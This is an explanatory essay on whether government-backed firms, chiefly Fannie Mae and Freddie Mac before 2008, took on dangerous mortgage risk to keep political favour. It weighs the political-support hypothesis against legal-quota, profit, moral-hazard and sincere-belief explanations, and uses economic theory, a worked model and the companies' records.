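# Do government-backed firms take dangerous risks to keep political support?

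## What it means for a firm to take risks for political support

A government-backed firm is a company, privately or publicly owned, whose business depends on subsidies, public contracts, a guarantee or legal privileges. Mortgage companies, nuclear plant operators, rocket builders and state banks can all be government-backed. Legislators and officials can take their advantages away, and usually expect something in return, such as cheap home loans, steady electricity or launches on schedule. Some of that work can do great harm if a firm does too much of it or does it badly. The question is whether government-backed firms do more of this dangerous work than they otherwise would because it keeps them in political favour.

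The best-known accusation of this kind concerns Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government took over in early September 2008 as their losses mounted. Economist Charles Calomiris and Peter Wallison, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, attributed the collapse to a political bargain in *Blame Fannie Mae and Congress for the Credit Mess*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 23 September (Calomiris and Wallison 2008).

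In their telling, an accounting scandal at Freddie Mac in 2003 and another at Fannie Mae in 2004 left both companies short of friends. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and at the Congressional Budget Office had found that the companies did little to lower mortgage rates. Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, wanted limits on their most profitable business. What the companies still had was their record of helping poorer families buy homes. So they promised more "affordable housing", Calomiris and Wallison argue, "in order to curry congressional support", and between 2004 and 2007 they became the largest buyers of subprime and Alt-A mortgages, with more than $1 trillion eventually at stake. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with damaged credit histories. Alt-A loans often come with little proof of the borrower's income.)

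Calomiris and Wallison also thought that Representative Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, had described the bargain at a 2003 hearing, when he said that Congress had given the companies a housing mission "in return for some of the arrangements which are of some benefit to them". His remark is good evidence of what one legislator expected, but the accusation is about the companies' managers, and the remark is much weaker evidence of what they intended.

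The general version of the accusation is the political-support hypothesis, that government-backed firms expand dangerous mission activity to keep their privileges. Mission activity is socially valued work that politicians expect in return for those privileges, in this case buying the mortgages of lower-income households. Political support is the willingness of legislators and officials to keep granting those privileges.

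Exposure is how much harm or loss a firm could suffer or cause through an activity, and it is hard to measure. Jaffee (2010), in *The Role of the GSEs and Housing Policy in the Financial Crisis*, tabulated Fannie Mae's own figures for September 2009. The company reported $8 billion of subprime loans among the mortgages it guaranteed. Adding Alt-A loans and loans with other risky features, such as very small down payments, brought the total to $857 billion. Whether exposure rose, and by how much, can therefore depend on which loans an analyst counts as risky.

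### Why the charter was worth protecting

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks and other lenders, which then have money to lend again. They do not lend to households themselves. They bundle many of the loans into securities, sell these to investors, and, for a fee, promise to cover any payments that homeowners miss. They also keep some mortgages and securities as investments, which they finance mostly by borrowing. When the government stepped in, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgage debt, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015). They are still under federal control. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, says that they back about half of the roughly $16 trillion in outstanding US mortgages.

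Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), shareholder-owned companies with charters from the US Congress. Each charter is a law that creates the company, sets its purpose and lists its privileges. Congress founded Fannie Mae as a federal agency in 1938 and made it a shareholder-owned company in 1968 to take its debt off the federal books. Oesterle's *The Collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* lists the privileges that came with the charters. The companies paid no state or local income tax and did not have to register their securities with the market regulator. The Treasury could buy their debt, and trustees could treat their bonds like government bonds.

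Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's most valuable privilege was an implicit guarantee, meaning that investors believed the US government would rescue them although no law required it to. The companies' securities carried explicit statements that the government did not back them. Frame and colleagues trace the investors' belief to the companies' charter benefits, including a credit line at the Treasury, and to two earlier occasions when the government had helped troubled GSEs. This belief let the two companies borrow at interest rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than their own finances justified.

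Poole's *GSE Risks* (2005) discusses how investors' belief in a federal guarantee turned into profit. William Poole, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, knew of no investment fund that bought long-term corporate bonds with money raised by issuing its own bonds. He guessed that such a fund could not earn enough on the difference in interest rates without an implied federal guarantee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were doing much the same thing with mortgages, on a scale of more than $1.5 trillion at the end of 2003. A saving of 20 to 40 basis points on that sum comes to roughly $3 billion to $6 billion a year, though part of the saving reached home buyers as lower interest rates. The Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse* estimates that the investment business produced half or more of the companies' profits just before the federal takeover.

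A company in this position has a great deal to lose in Congress. Poole listed six risks that the two companies faced. Five are familiar to any bank: borrowers may default or repay early, interest rates may move the wrong way, lenders may refuse to renew short-term loans, and internal systems may fail. The sixth is political risk, which he defined as the possibility of "regulatory or statutory revisions that could adversely affect" holders of the firm's debt or shares. For other kinds of firm, it is more useful to define political risk slightly more widely, as the chance that a change in law, regulation or official favour reduces the firm's value.

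Poole worried mostly about interest rates. In January 2005 he said the companies did "a fine job" on credit risk, partly because they avoided buying many mortgages with small down payments. But according to Calomiris and Wallison, the companies were already eager to buy subprime loans by then. Either the shift toward subprime loans was still small or it was hard to see from outside.

Firms can manage political risk without endangering anyone. In a paper quoted at length in Limited Modified Hangout's blog post *The Last Trillion-Dollar Commitment* (2009), Calomiris and Wallison describe how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did this. The two companies spent $174.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2008, and they and their employees gave more than $14.6 million to the campaigns of members of Congress. Fannie Mae in particular opened local offices in the districts of important lawmakers and often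 hired the lawmakers' relatives to work in them. Anyone who argues that the two companies took dangerous risks to keep political support has to explain why these methods were not enough.

Calomiris and Wallison argue that the scandals had discredited everything about the companies except their housing mission. In 2005 the Senate Banking Committee also threatened a major source of their profit by adopting a bill that would have barred them from holding mortgage portfolios. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

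### Four other explanations

Several motives could lead a company to buy a trillion dollars of risky mortgages, and political support is only one of them.

The law may have left the two companies no choice about taking these risks. In 1992 Congress ordered the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to set housing goals, the shares of the companies' mortgage purchases that had to serve lower-income borrowers and areas. HUD raised the target for low- and moderate-income households from 40 percent to 55 percent between 1996 and 2007. A company that buys riskier loans because it would otherwise miss a legal quota is obeying an order. Wallison moved towards this explanation. In 2008 he and Calomiris had described the companies as taking the risks voluntarily. In *Dissenting Statement* (2011), his dissent from the report of the official commission on the financial crisis, Wallison says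 that the companies had been acquiring risky loans to meet HUD's goals.

The legal and political accounts overlap in Oesterle's history. In 1991, while critics were pressing Congress to revoke the charters, Fannie Mae's chief executive, Jim Johnson, announced a $10 billion affordable-housing initiative. He then persuaded Congress to write housing goals into the 1992 law. Oesterle, a law professor, regards this as a successful campaign to save the charter. If he is right, Fannie Mae helped create the housing goals it later had to meet, so even if it made its 2005 purchases to comply with the law, they stemmed partly from its earlier effort to keep political support.

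Alternatively, the loans may simply have looked profitable, or necessary to hold market share. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed Fannie Mae's "quest for bigger market share, profits, and bonuses". Between 2003 and the end of 2006, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of new mortgage business fell by about 20 percentage points, by Jaffee's figures, while subprime lending by others grew by about as much. The two companies already had nearly all of the market for standard loans, so further growth meant riskier ones. CJR's *Wall Street Sank Freddie and Fannie* (2008), which appeared two weeks before Calomiris and Wallison's article, put this bluntly, arguing that investment banks had pushed the two companies aside and that the damage ran from Wall Street to them. The commission's *The Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* also records a commercial motive for later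 purchases. Fannie Mae's chief business officer, Robert Levin, recalled thinking "It was a good time to buy" after August 2007, when private competitors were dropping out and prices were falling.

Frame and colleagues write that the housing goals gave the companies "political cover" to expand and take more risk. This is a version of the profit explanation, in which a firm takes risks because they are profitable and its mission keeps critics quiet. Under the political-support hypothesis, the firm wants political favour and accepts the risks needed to win it. The two explanations are easy to confuse because an outsider would see the same loans and the same speeches about home ownership in either case.

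A third rival explanation is that the firm expected a rescue. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. If a risky mortgage paid off, Fannie Mae's shareholders kept the profit. If enough of them failed, the losses would exceed the company's thin capital and fall on bondholders or taxpayers. The law required the companies to hold capital of only 2.5 percent of the assets on their books and 0.45 percent of the securities they guaranteed for others. Bondholders normally restrain a reckless borrower by charging it more, but Jaffee points out that these bondholders had little reason to, since they expected the government to pay. In September 2008 they turned out to be right. This explanation overlaps with the political one. Poole told investors that what would happen in a solvency crisis was a political question, so a firm that keeps its friends in Congress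 also protects its chance of a rescue.

Finally, managers may have believed in the mission. In 1994 Johnson raised Fannie Mae's affordable-housing pledge to $1 trillion, and an executive convinced that home ownership was good for poor families could have made that pledge even if the charter had been safe. Sincere belief is the hardest of the four explanations to rule out, because it would lead to many of the same purchases as seeking political support, and a clever lobbyist would claim to hold it anyway.

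### Evidence that would tell them apart

If a firm takes risks to keep political support, its exposure should rise when that support is threatened and fall when the threat passes. If the law compels the risks, exposure should rise when a quota rises. If the firm is seeking profit, exposure should respond to prices and competitors. A firm that counts on a rescue has reason to take risks all the time, and a threat to its privileges might even make it more careful, because the rescue would look less certain.

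Jaffee shows that the two companies took on large interest-rate and liquidity risks throughout the 1990s, when they had wide support in both parties and no politician had asked for those risks. This fits moral hazard well, but the later turn to risky borrowers may also have had another cause. The scandals, the loss of market share to private lenders and the rising housing goals all fell within the same few years, so a study of one pair of companies in one episode cannot separate their effects. Comparisons of many firms that came under threat at different times are more likely to do so.

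A firm seeking political favour would also direct its risk-taking to what politicians value. It would buy loans that count towards its mission, perhaps in the states of the lawmakers who oversee it, and do more than the legal minimum, whereas a firm seeking profit would buy whatever paid best. The evidence on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is mixed. Calomiris and Wallison note that HUD had allowed subprime loans to count towards its housing goals since 1995. Jaffee replies, in effect, that the regulators' calculations left out the riskiest categories of subprime loan, and that the companies missed their goals at several points between 2005 and 2008 without serious consequences. A company that feared its regulator, or was desperate to please it, would presumably have tried harder to meet them. But a company might also win favour by impressing a committee chairman with headline totals, even if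 it missed a sub-target that few people followed. Loss of market share makes the companies' motives harder still to separate. Levin (2010) testified that private lenders' new products attracted low-income borrowers and so threatened Fannie Mae's ability to meet its goals. By that account, a single purchase could help the company regain market share, comply with the law and please Congress.

The most demanding test of whether a firm takes risks for political support is whether it accepts a lower expected return, or more risk for the same return, than other available loans would have offered. This sacrifice has to be evident when the firm buys the loans. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but that figure doesn't show that they made such a sacrifice, because private lenders with no charter to protect also lost heavily on risky mortgages they had expected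 to be profitable.

Calomiris and Wallison applied their own cost test to a Freddie Mac project. On 20 November 2006 the office of Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat on the Banking Committee, announced that Freddie Mac would commit up to $100 million to relieve a housing shortage around Fort Drum and Watertown. Schumer had urged both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in June to propose plans. This kind of informal official pressure, without a legal order, is called moral suasion. They reason that nobody would have needed to urge the project if it had been profitable.

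The logic is sound but limited, and the example is weak evidence for it. Senators like to take credit for deals that would have happened anyway, and a company can overlook a decent investment until someone points it out. The sum is also one ten-thousandth of the $1 trillion in the original accusation, so small favours like this could be common and still explain almost none of the danger.

Jaffee wrote that if the same loans earn a profit and satisfy the housing goals, the two motives are "observationally equivalent", and no amount of data on purchases will distinguish them. The same is true of profit and political favour. Telling them apart requires either cases where the motives conflict, such as a loan that pleases a committee but pays badly or one that pays well but earns no political credit, or documents in which managers recorded their reasons before they knew the outcome.

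## What economic theory predicts

When a loan both earns a profit and pleases Congress, it is hard to tell why a firm bought it. Theory can help by showing when the pursuit of profit and the pursuit of political support would lead a firm to act differently. Economists had studied parts of the bargain between governments and favoured firms long before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. Richard Posner explained why regulated firms keep supplying services that lose money, and Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why companies employ people they do not need. Both explanations support parts of the political-support hypothesis. Michael Keeley explained why American banks, after decades of relative calm, took much more risk in the 1980s. His explanation weighs against the hypothesis because it implies that a firm with valuable privileges should be careful not to lose them.

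### Mission work as a hidden tax

When the American legal scholar Posner wrote *Taxation by Regulation* (1971), people who studied regulated industries usually assumed that governments regulated either to imitate the results of competition or to shield the regulated firms from it. Neither aim explains what he called "internal subsidies", in which a firm provides one service at a loss, sometimes indefinitely, and covers the loss with profits from another. He concluded that governments also use regulation as a kind of tax.

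A government can protect a firm from competitors, or let it charge some customers more than it costs to serve them. In return, the firm serves other customers at a loss. The customers who overpay are in effect paying a tax that no legislature voted for.

Suppose a railway earns $10 million a year on a busy line and loses $4 million on a rural one. If rivals are allowed to run trains on the busy line, fares there will fall and the profit that covers the rural line's loss will disappear. The railway therefore needs legal protection to keep the rural line open, and politicians who want the rural line have a reason to keep protecting the railway.

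Cross-subsidies, in which some people pay more so that others can pay less, are common. Brooks, Galle and Maher's *Cross-Subsidies* (2018) traces them through American telecommunications law, intellectual property and employee benefits. Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, healthy men pay higher premiums that help to cover the care of women and of people in poor health. Critics of the law argue that open taxes would be better, partly because voters can see them. A firm that depends on a hidden subsidy may prefer that voters not see it.

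Posner's argument explains why a privileged firm would accept unprofitable mission activity. The firm still gains as long as the activity costs it less than the privileges bring in. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's borrowing advantage could cover the losses from a good deal of bad lending, even after part of that advantage went to home buyers.

But a rural railway line is not dangerous, because everyone involved knows that it loses about the same amount every year, whereas a risky mortgage can earn money for years before it loses any. Posner's firm also provides the unprofitable service because its regulator expects it to, which is closer to the legal explanation of the mortgage purchases than to the political one. Explaining why a firm would volunteer for mission activity requires a theory of what managers and politicians can offer each other.

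### Jobs in exchange for subsidies

State-owned companies often waste money in ways everybody can see. Air France and Olympic Airways, the Greek national airline, were notorious for employing too many people. Italian state companies built some plants that hired workers but never produced anything. Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, argued that the waste persisted because politicians wanted it, since the surplus workers and their unions were political supporters.

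Their model has a politician, a manager who acts for the shareholders, and a Treasury that pays but does not bargain. The politician wants the firm to hire workers it does not need, and the manager wants a subsidy. From a deal, the politician gets the political value of the surplus jobs, minus the political harm from pushing the subsidy past the finance ministry, plus any bribe. The manager gets his share of the profits and the subsidy, minus the surplus wages and any bribe he pays.

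A dollar of subsidy generally hurts a politician less than losing a dollar of personal money would, because the public pays for it. If a firm's manager controls hiring and has no deal with the politician, the firm hires no surplus workers and receives no subsidy. If they make a deal, the manager hires surplus workers in return for a subsidy. They keep adding workers until the last one is worth only as much to the politician as the political harm from subsidizing that worker's wage. For example, if the wage is $40,000 and each dollar of subsidy does the politician 50 cents' worth of political harm, they add workers until the last one is worth $20,000 to the politician, although the public pays $40,000 and the worker produces nothing.

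If the politician instead controls hiring, as he does in a conventional state company or through regulation of a private one, he can order the firm to take on workers until its profit is gone and the manager has nothing left to bargain with. Shleifer and Vishny conclude from this that a regulated private firm may carry more surplus workers than a public one, because the politician can make its shareholders bear the surplus wages, while in a public firm the Treasury pays them and he has to answer for the expense.

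The question of who controls hiring in this model closely resembles a dispute about why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought risky loans. If the government's housing goals forced them to, they were in the position of the regulated private firm. If their managers bought more than the goals required, hoping that Congress would leave the charters alone, they were trading mission activity for privileges. The same company could have done both in the same year, buying loans up to the goal because it had to and beyond the goal to protect its charter.

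Shleifer and Vishny's analysis of bribes also bears on an objection to the political-support hypothesis, that ordinary lobbying should have been enough to protect the two companies. In their model, a manager who bribes the politician gets a larger subsidy and keeps fewer surplus workers, because cash costs him less than the workers do. But bribery is illegal, and a manager who has paid cannot go to court if the politician asks for more. So firms often have to offer favours in kind instead. Lobbying and campaign donations fall somewhere between the two. They are legal, but what they can buy is limited, and a firm that has reached the limit can still offer mission activity. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent heavily on lobbying, but that doesn't settle whether they had reached the limit.

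In the model, when politicians compete for votes by promising jobs, they value surplus jobs more, so surplus jobs increase and, if there are no bribes, subsidies do too. Shleifer and Vishny add that politicians can also compete by promising lower taxes, which would probably have the opposite effect. A stronger finance ministry reduces subsidies and, if there are no bribes, surplus jobs as well.

Shleifer and Vishny assume that a government cannot openly subsidise the wealthy shareholders of a very profitable firm without a scandal, a limit they call a "decency" constraint. Without bribes, such a firm keeps no surplus workers if its managers control hiring, because the politician has no acceptable way to compensate it. An implicit guarantee would avoid this limit because it does not appear as a payment in the federal budget.

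A firm that employs surplus workers pays a known wage bill every month. The loss from a dangerous activity is uncertain, may come years later, and may fall partly on other people. Taking risks can therefore be a cheaper way for the firm to keep political support than providing jobs. A manager who pays $40,000 for a surplus worker will want at least $40,000 in return. If he instead makes a batch of loans that he expects to lose $40,000, and expects the public to bear half the loss, he will need only $20,000 in return.

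Shleifer and Vishny illustrate their model with cases but do not test it. One case is Crédit Lyonnais, a French state bank that lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist Party. Such cases can show that the bargain is possible but not how often it happens. *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) applies a similar model to politically connected firms in developing countries, where there is more systematic evidence on what such firms give in return.

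### Having something to lose

Keeley tried to explain why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s, when deposit insurance had given US banks a reason to gamble for about fifty years. Under deposit insurance, a government fund repays customers when a bank fails. Banks paid a fixed premium whatever risks they took, and insured depositors had no reason to move their money out of a reckless bank. This is a textbook case of moral hazard.

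Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that valuable charters had discouraged banks from taking risks. A charter is a licence to run a bank, and its value comes from the profits the bank expects to earn with it. Economists call the future profit that a firm would lose along with its licence, charter or privileges its franchise value. Keeley argued that as competition made charters less valuable, banks bought riskier assets and held less capital. He tested this in a 1988 working paper, using data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

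Much of the lost value had come from laws that limited competition, as *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes. Before 1970, about two-thirds of the states restricted bank branching within their borders, and holding companies could not buy banks in other states. A small-town bank might have faced little competition for its customers. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, the states and Congress lifted most of these limits, while cash machines and money market funds added other competition. During the 1980s, an average of almost 100 US banks failed each year, the highest rate in half a century.

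Demsetz and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which lends recklessly until it has a profitable business to protect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the bank's owners have $4 million of their own money in it and can make a loan with an even chance of earning $10 million or losing $20 million. On average the loan loses $5 million. But the owners keep the $10 million if it goes well and lose only their $4 million if it goes badly, so on average they gain $3 million. The insurer bears the other $16 million of the loss. Now suppose the bank also has a profitable business worth $10 million, which would vanish if the bank failed. The owners would then lose $2 million on average, so they turn the loan down.

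The evidence for this effect among banks is fairly good. Demsetz and colleagues followed more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and measured risk by how much their share prices varied from week to week. Companies with low franchise value were riskier than those with high franchise value in every year except 1989, when the two groups were about equal. The relationship held after adjusting for the companies' size and for income growth in their states. Companies with high franchise value held more capital, and they made about as many risky loans as the others but spread them more widely. However, good management might make a company both valuable and cautious, and the regressions that compare each company with itself over time only partly address this problem.

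The savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, are a more severe example. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the value of their mortgages fell sharply, which cost them much of their capital while they were also losing franchise value. With little left to lose, many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually had to rescue the insurance fund. A milder form of this incentive remains. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* (Flanagan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that insurance premiums still do not fully keep up with changes in the value of the insurance, and that riskier banks supply more deposits as a result.

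By Keeley's reasoning, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should have been among the most careful companies in the country, since few firms had charters worth as much. But they took large interest-rate risks in the 1990s. One possible reason is that their owners did not believe a loss would cost them the charter. Another is that Congress could vote to revoke their charters even while they were solvent, whereas the bank in Keeley's argument loses its charter by failing. Caution protects a company against failure, but it may be the wrong response to the threat of a vote.

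### A worked example

A small model puts these forces together. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

A firm chooses its exposure x, in units of $10 billion, so that x = 5 means $50 billion of risky mission activity. Its privileges are worth V = $20 billion to it. The chance that it keeps them is

p(x) = 0.5 + (b − q)x

A firm with no mission activity has a one in two chance of keeping its privileges. Each unit of exposure raises that chance by b, because politicians value the activity, and lowers it by q, because some of the activity fails where voters can see it, for example as rows of foreclosed houses in a committee chairman's district. If a unit is $10 billion of lending and b is 0.01, each extra $10 billion raises the chance by one percentage point, before subtracting q.

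The expected loss from the activity is C(x) = 0.02x², in billions of dollars. Losses grow faster than exposure because the firm takes the safest business first, and doubling exposure quadruples the expected loss. The public bears a share s of that loss, through insurance, a guarantee or a rescue. The firm chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

p(x)V − (1 − s)C(x)

One more unit of exposure is worth (b − q)V to the firm in improved prospects. It costs the firm 0.04(1 − s)x in expected losses. The firm expands until the two are equal, which gives

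x* = (b − q)V / (0.04(1 − s))

For different values of b, q and s, the results are as follows.

| b | q | s | Best x | Exposure | Chance of keeping privileges | Expected loss | Part borne by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 5 | $50 billion | 55% | $0.5 billion | none |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | $100 billion | 60% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | $200 billion | 90% | $8 billion | $4 billion |
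| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 | 3 | $30 billion | 51.8% | $0.18 billion | none |
| 0.01 | 0.01 or more | any below 1 | 0 | none | 50% | none | none |

The firm in the top row bears all its own losses but still accepts an expected loss of $0.5 billion, because a five-percentage-point better chance of keeping a $20 billion privilege is worth $1 billion. So a firm can take political risks without moral hazard. When the public bears half the loss, the firm doubles its exposure and the public's cost rises from zero to $1 billion. If politicians also value the activity twice as much, exposure doubles again.

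In this example, moral hazard multiplies an existing motive. If an extra unit loses as much support as it wins, the firm stays out even when the public would bear nearly all the loss. Real firms also take risks for other reasons, mainly profit, and moral hazard multiplies those motives too.

A higher value of the privileges, V, can raise or lower exposure, and this is where the political-support hypothesis conflicts with Keeley. When b is greater than q, a larger V increases exposure because the firm has more to protect and mission activity protects it. With the values in the table's top row, raising V from $20 billion to $40 billion would double exposure to $100 billion. When q is greater than b, a larger V gives the firm a reason to reduce exposure. The table cannot show this because a firm with only a political motive already chooses zero exposure in that case. So suppose that each unit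 of the activity also earns an ordinary profit of $0.2 billion, and that s is zero. The best choice becomes x* = (0.2 + (b − q)V) / 0.04, which is 5 for a firm with no privileges. If b exceeds q by 0.004, the firm chooses 7 when V is $20 billion and 9 when V is $40 billion. If q exceeds b by 0.004, it chooses 3 and 1 respectively.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a model of accident risk by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its assets, so it has a motive to survive. If accident costs are the biggest threat to its survival, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the bigger threat, it takes too little, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout cites studies in which firms with thin margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries,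 though he notes that tight budgets could explain this without any survival motive. A government-backed firm faces the same kind of choice, except that the threat competing with accidents is a hostile legislature rather than poor profits.

The starting chance of 0.5 does not appear in the formula for x*. If a scandal cut it to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the firm would choose the same exposure. This complicates the seemingly obvious test of whether firms take more risk when their privileges are threatened. In the model, they do so only if the threat means that each extra unit of mission activity adds more to that chance. That is plausible when a vote is close, and less plausible when the firm is safe or its cause is already lost. Calomiris and Wallison's account of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needs this extra step, and they supply a version of it in their argument about the accounting scandals.

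The timing of harm also matters. When a rocket explodes on television, the firm is blamed the same day, but a mortgage can take years to default, and by then the legislators who asked for it may have left office. The firm gives full weight to the support it wins today and little to the support it will lose later, so b is likely to exceed q when harms are slow or hidden. If the political-support hypothesis is right, seeking support should increase risk-taking most where the damage comes late or is hard to trace to one firm. Firms whose failures are immediate and public should behave more like Keeley's careful banks.

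### What the example leaves out

The model treats a firm as one person with a long memory, but real decisions are made by managers who may be gone in three years. A chief executive who expects to retire before the losses arrive bears less of them than the shareholders do, which has the same effect as raising s. Trout reports that much sociological research finds that managers resist safety spending when it conflicts with profit. But managers can also be more cautious than owners, because a shareholder can own many companies while a manager depends on one job. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argue that managers' dislike of risk may offset the moral hazard that deposit insurance creates, and they find that both ownership structure and franchise value affect a bank's risk. An executive can have both a short horizon and a dislike of risk, and may avoid anything likely to go wrong this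 year while paying little attention to what might go wrong in ten years.

New rivals reduce the profit from a privilege, so V falls. This led Keeley's banks to gamble more, but a firm that takes risks for political reasons would take fewer because it would have less to protect. Rivals may also affect b. If private lenders start serving poorer borrowers, as they did in the years before 2007, a government-backed lender has a weaker claim to be special. The theory does not determine whether it would then give up on the mission or expand to prove that it is still needed.

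Politicians are also less reliable than p(x) suggests. Favours are not enforceable contracts, and a politician who has received one can ask for another. Shleifer and Vishny mention state companies in French-speaking Africa whose managers had incentive contracts to run them efficiently. When the managers began to lay people off, politicians often discarded the contracts and ordered a return to the old policies. A firm that expects this may decide that political favour is not worth seeking. Or it may conclude that goodwill fades and must be renewed every year, in which case a calculation for a single year understates the exposure it will build up.

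The public's share of the loss may not be fixed either. Trout uses the term charity hazard for the moral hazard of expecting government aid after a disaster, which he considers a possible problem for AI developers as well as banks. A firm that has pleased politicians with a large mission may be more likely to be rescued, so exposure would raise both its chance of keeping its privileges and the share of its losses that someone else pays. The two motives would reinforce each other and be harder to tell apart.

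Finally, the example gives no value to the mission. Some of the $50 billion of lending in the top row might go to families who buy good homes and keep up their payments for thirty years. The model can show that a firm takes on more exposure than its own profits justify, but whether that is too much for society depends on benefits the model leaves out.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

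The useful predictions are those that only one explanation makes.

If a firm buys risky loans only because a legal quota requires them, its purchases will bunch just above the quota, probably near the end of the year. A cautious firm may overshoot a little in case regulators reject some of its loans, so only a large excess suggests a political motive.

A firm that wants political favour may even take less risk in areas politicians ignore, such as bets on interest rates, to leave room for mission lending. A manager who sincerely believes in the mission would make the same loans as one seeking favour, but would continue when there is no favour to win, such as after the firm's privileges are secure or in districts whose representatives have no influence.

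The last row of the table describes a firm that follows Keeley's lesson and avoids risk to protect its privileges. Such caution would not explain the mortgage purchases, but it is the main reason to doubt that government-backed firms are reckless in general.

| Explanation | What should move exposure | Prediction that the others do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Political support | How much extra mission activity could sway a coming decision on the firm's privileges | The firm gives up return on activity that politicians can see, beyond what the law requires, and cuts back once the decision is over |
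| Legal quota | The size of the quota | Purchases rise to just above the quota and stop, even when the firm's privileges are in danger |
| Profit or market share | Prices and competitors | The firm takes equally profitable risks that earn no political credit, and drops mission activity that stops paying |
| Expected rescue | The share of losses that others will bear | The firm takes risks that no politician wants, and reduces them when its guarantee becomes less certain or more expensive |
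| Sincere belief | Managers' convictions | The firm continues when the activity brings neither profit nor favour |
| Protecting franchise value | The value of the privileges | Risks of every kind, including mission activity, fall as the privileges become more valuable |

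## What Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own records show

In an internal presentation dated 14 June 2005, "Costs and Benefits of Mission Activities", some Fannie Mae managers came close to explaining why the company accepted risks whose outcome they did not yet know. They called its mission activities the quid pro quo for the benefits of its charter, and estimated that these activities had cost it about $200 million a year from 2000 to 2004.

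Fannie Mae was in serious trouble at the time. Its top officers had resigned in late 2004, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, confirmed that the company had overstated its earnings. On 19 May, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO 2005), which supervised the two companies' finances, announced that Fannie Mae had held far too little capital at the end of 2004. Its capital had recovered by the end of March, but OFHEO was still checking every week whether it would reach 30 percent above the legal minimum by the end of September. Six days after the presentation, Utt (2005) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Time to Reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* that the scandal had removed any doubt about the need for new rules.

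Barney Frank had described the same exchange from Congress's side in 2003, so by June 2005 both sides had described it. Some of Fannie Mae's managers did see the mission as what the company owed in return for its charter, which settles one part of the political-support hypothesis.

A company can bear that cost without taking dangerous risks, though, as Posner's railway does with its half-empty rural trains. The presentation is relevant to dangerous risk-taking because it also lists more subprime lending as one way for Fannie Mae to meet its future housing goals.

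### What the mission cost

Fannie Mae decided in 1986 to give up its charter and become an ordinary private company, according to *Government Housing Policies in the Lead Up to the Financial Crisis* (Pinto 2010). It reversed the decision in 1987 because it concluded that its cheap borrowing and implicit guarantee were too valuable to lose, and it turned to protecting them. Edward Pinto is a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae and one of its harshest critics.

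The $200 million a year that the mission cost Fannie Mae was small compared with those advantages. In a mid-1990s study, Marvin Phaup of the Congressional Budget Office estimated the two companies' subsidy at over $6 billion a year. The office thought that home buyers received about two-thirds of it through lower mortgage rates and that the companies kept the rest, roughly $2 billion. Fannie Mae was the larger company, so it probably kept more than $1 billion, at least five times what the mission cost it. The subsidy also grew with the companies. The office's estimate for 2000 was $13.6 billion, although that figure also covers the Federal Home Loan Banks, a third group of government-sponsored lenders.

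By a rough calculation, the mission had to achieve little to be worth its cost. A charter advantage of $1 billion a year is worth about $10 billion to shareholders who want a 10 percent return. Spending $200 million a year to protect it makes sense if the spending lowers the chance of losing the charter that year by two percentage points. Fannie Mae could easily have believed in 2005 that its spending did so.

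The managers also found that, until 2003, mortgages counting towards the goals cost no more than others if Fannie Mae bought them through its ordinary channels. Most of the $200 million therefore probably came from special purchases or from the end of the period. The mission cost little until about the time private lenders started competing hard for the same borrowers.

The estimate leaves out the credit losses that came later. House prices rose throughout 2000 to 2004, so a borrower in difficulty could usually sell the house or refinance the loan. Fannie Mae later put its credit losses for the ten years to 2006 at $3.1 billion, a quarter of them in 2006 alone. The $200 million is therefore what the mission cost in good years, and is a poor measure of how dangerous the loans were. This evidence suggests that Fannie Mae knew it was giving up some profit for the mission, but the amount was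 less than 5 percent of its average annual income.

### Housing goals with a weak penalty

HUD's main goal was for a set share of the companies' purchases to serve low- and moderate-income households. The target was 42 percent from 1997 to 2000 and 50 percent from 2001 to 2004, then rose in steps to 56 percent in 2008. Other goals covered poorer areas and the poorest borrowers.

The table compares the main goal with the two companies' share of high-risk lending, using figures from the Retirement Income Journal's *Profits, Politics and the Ruin of Fannie, Freddie*. High-risk loans here are those for more than 80 percent of a home's value or to borrowers with credit scores below 660. The figures cover only loans small enough for the companies to buy.

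| Year | Low- and moderate-income goal | Companies' share of high-risk loans | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
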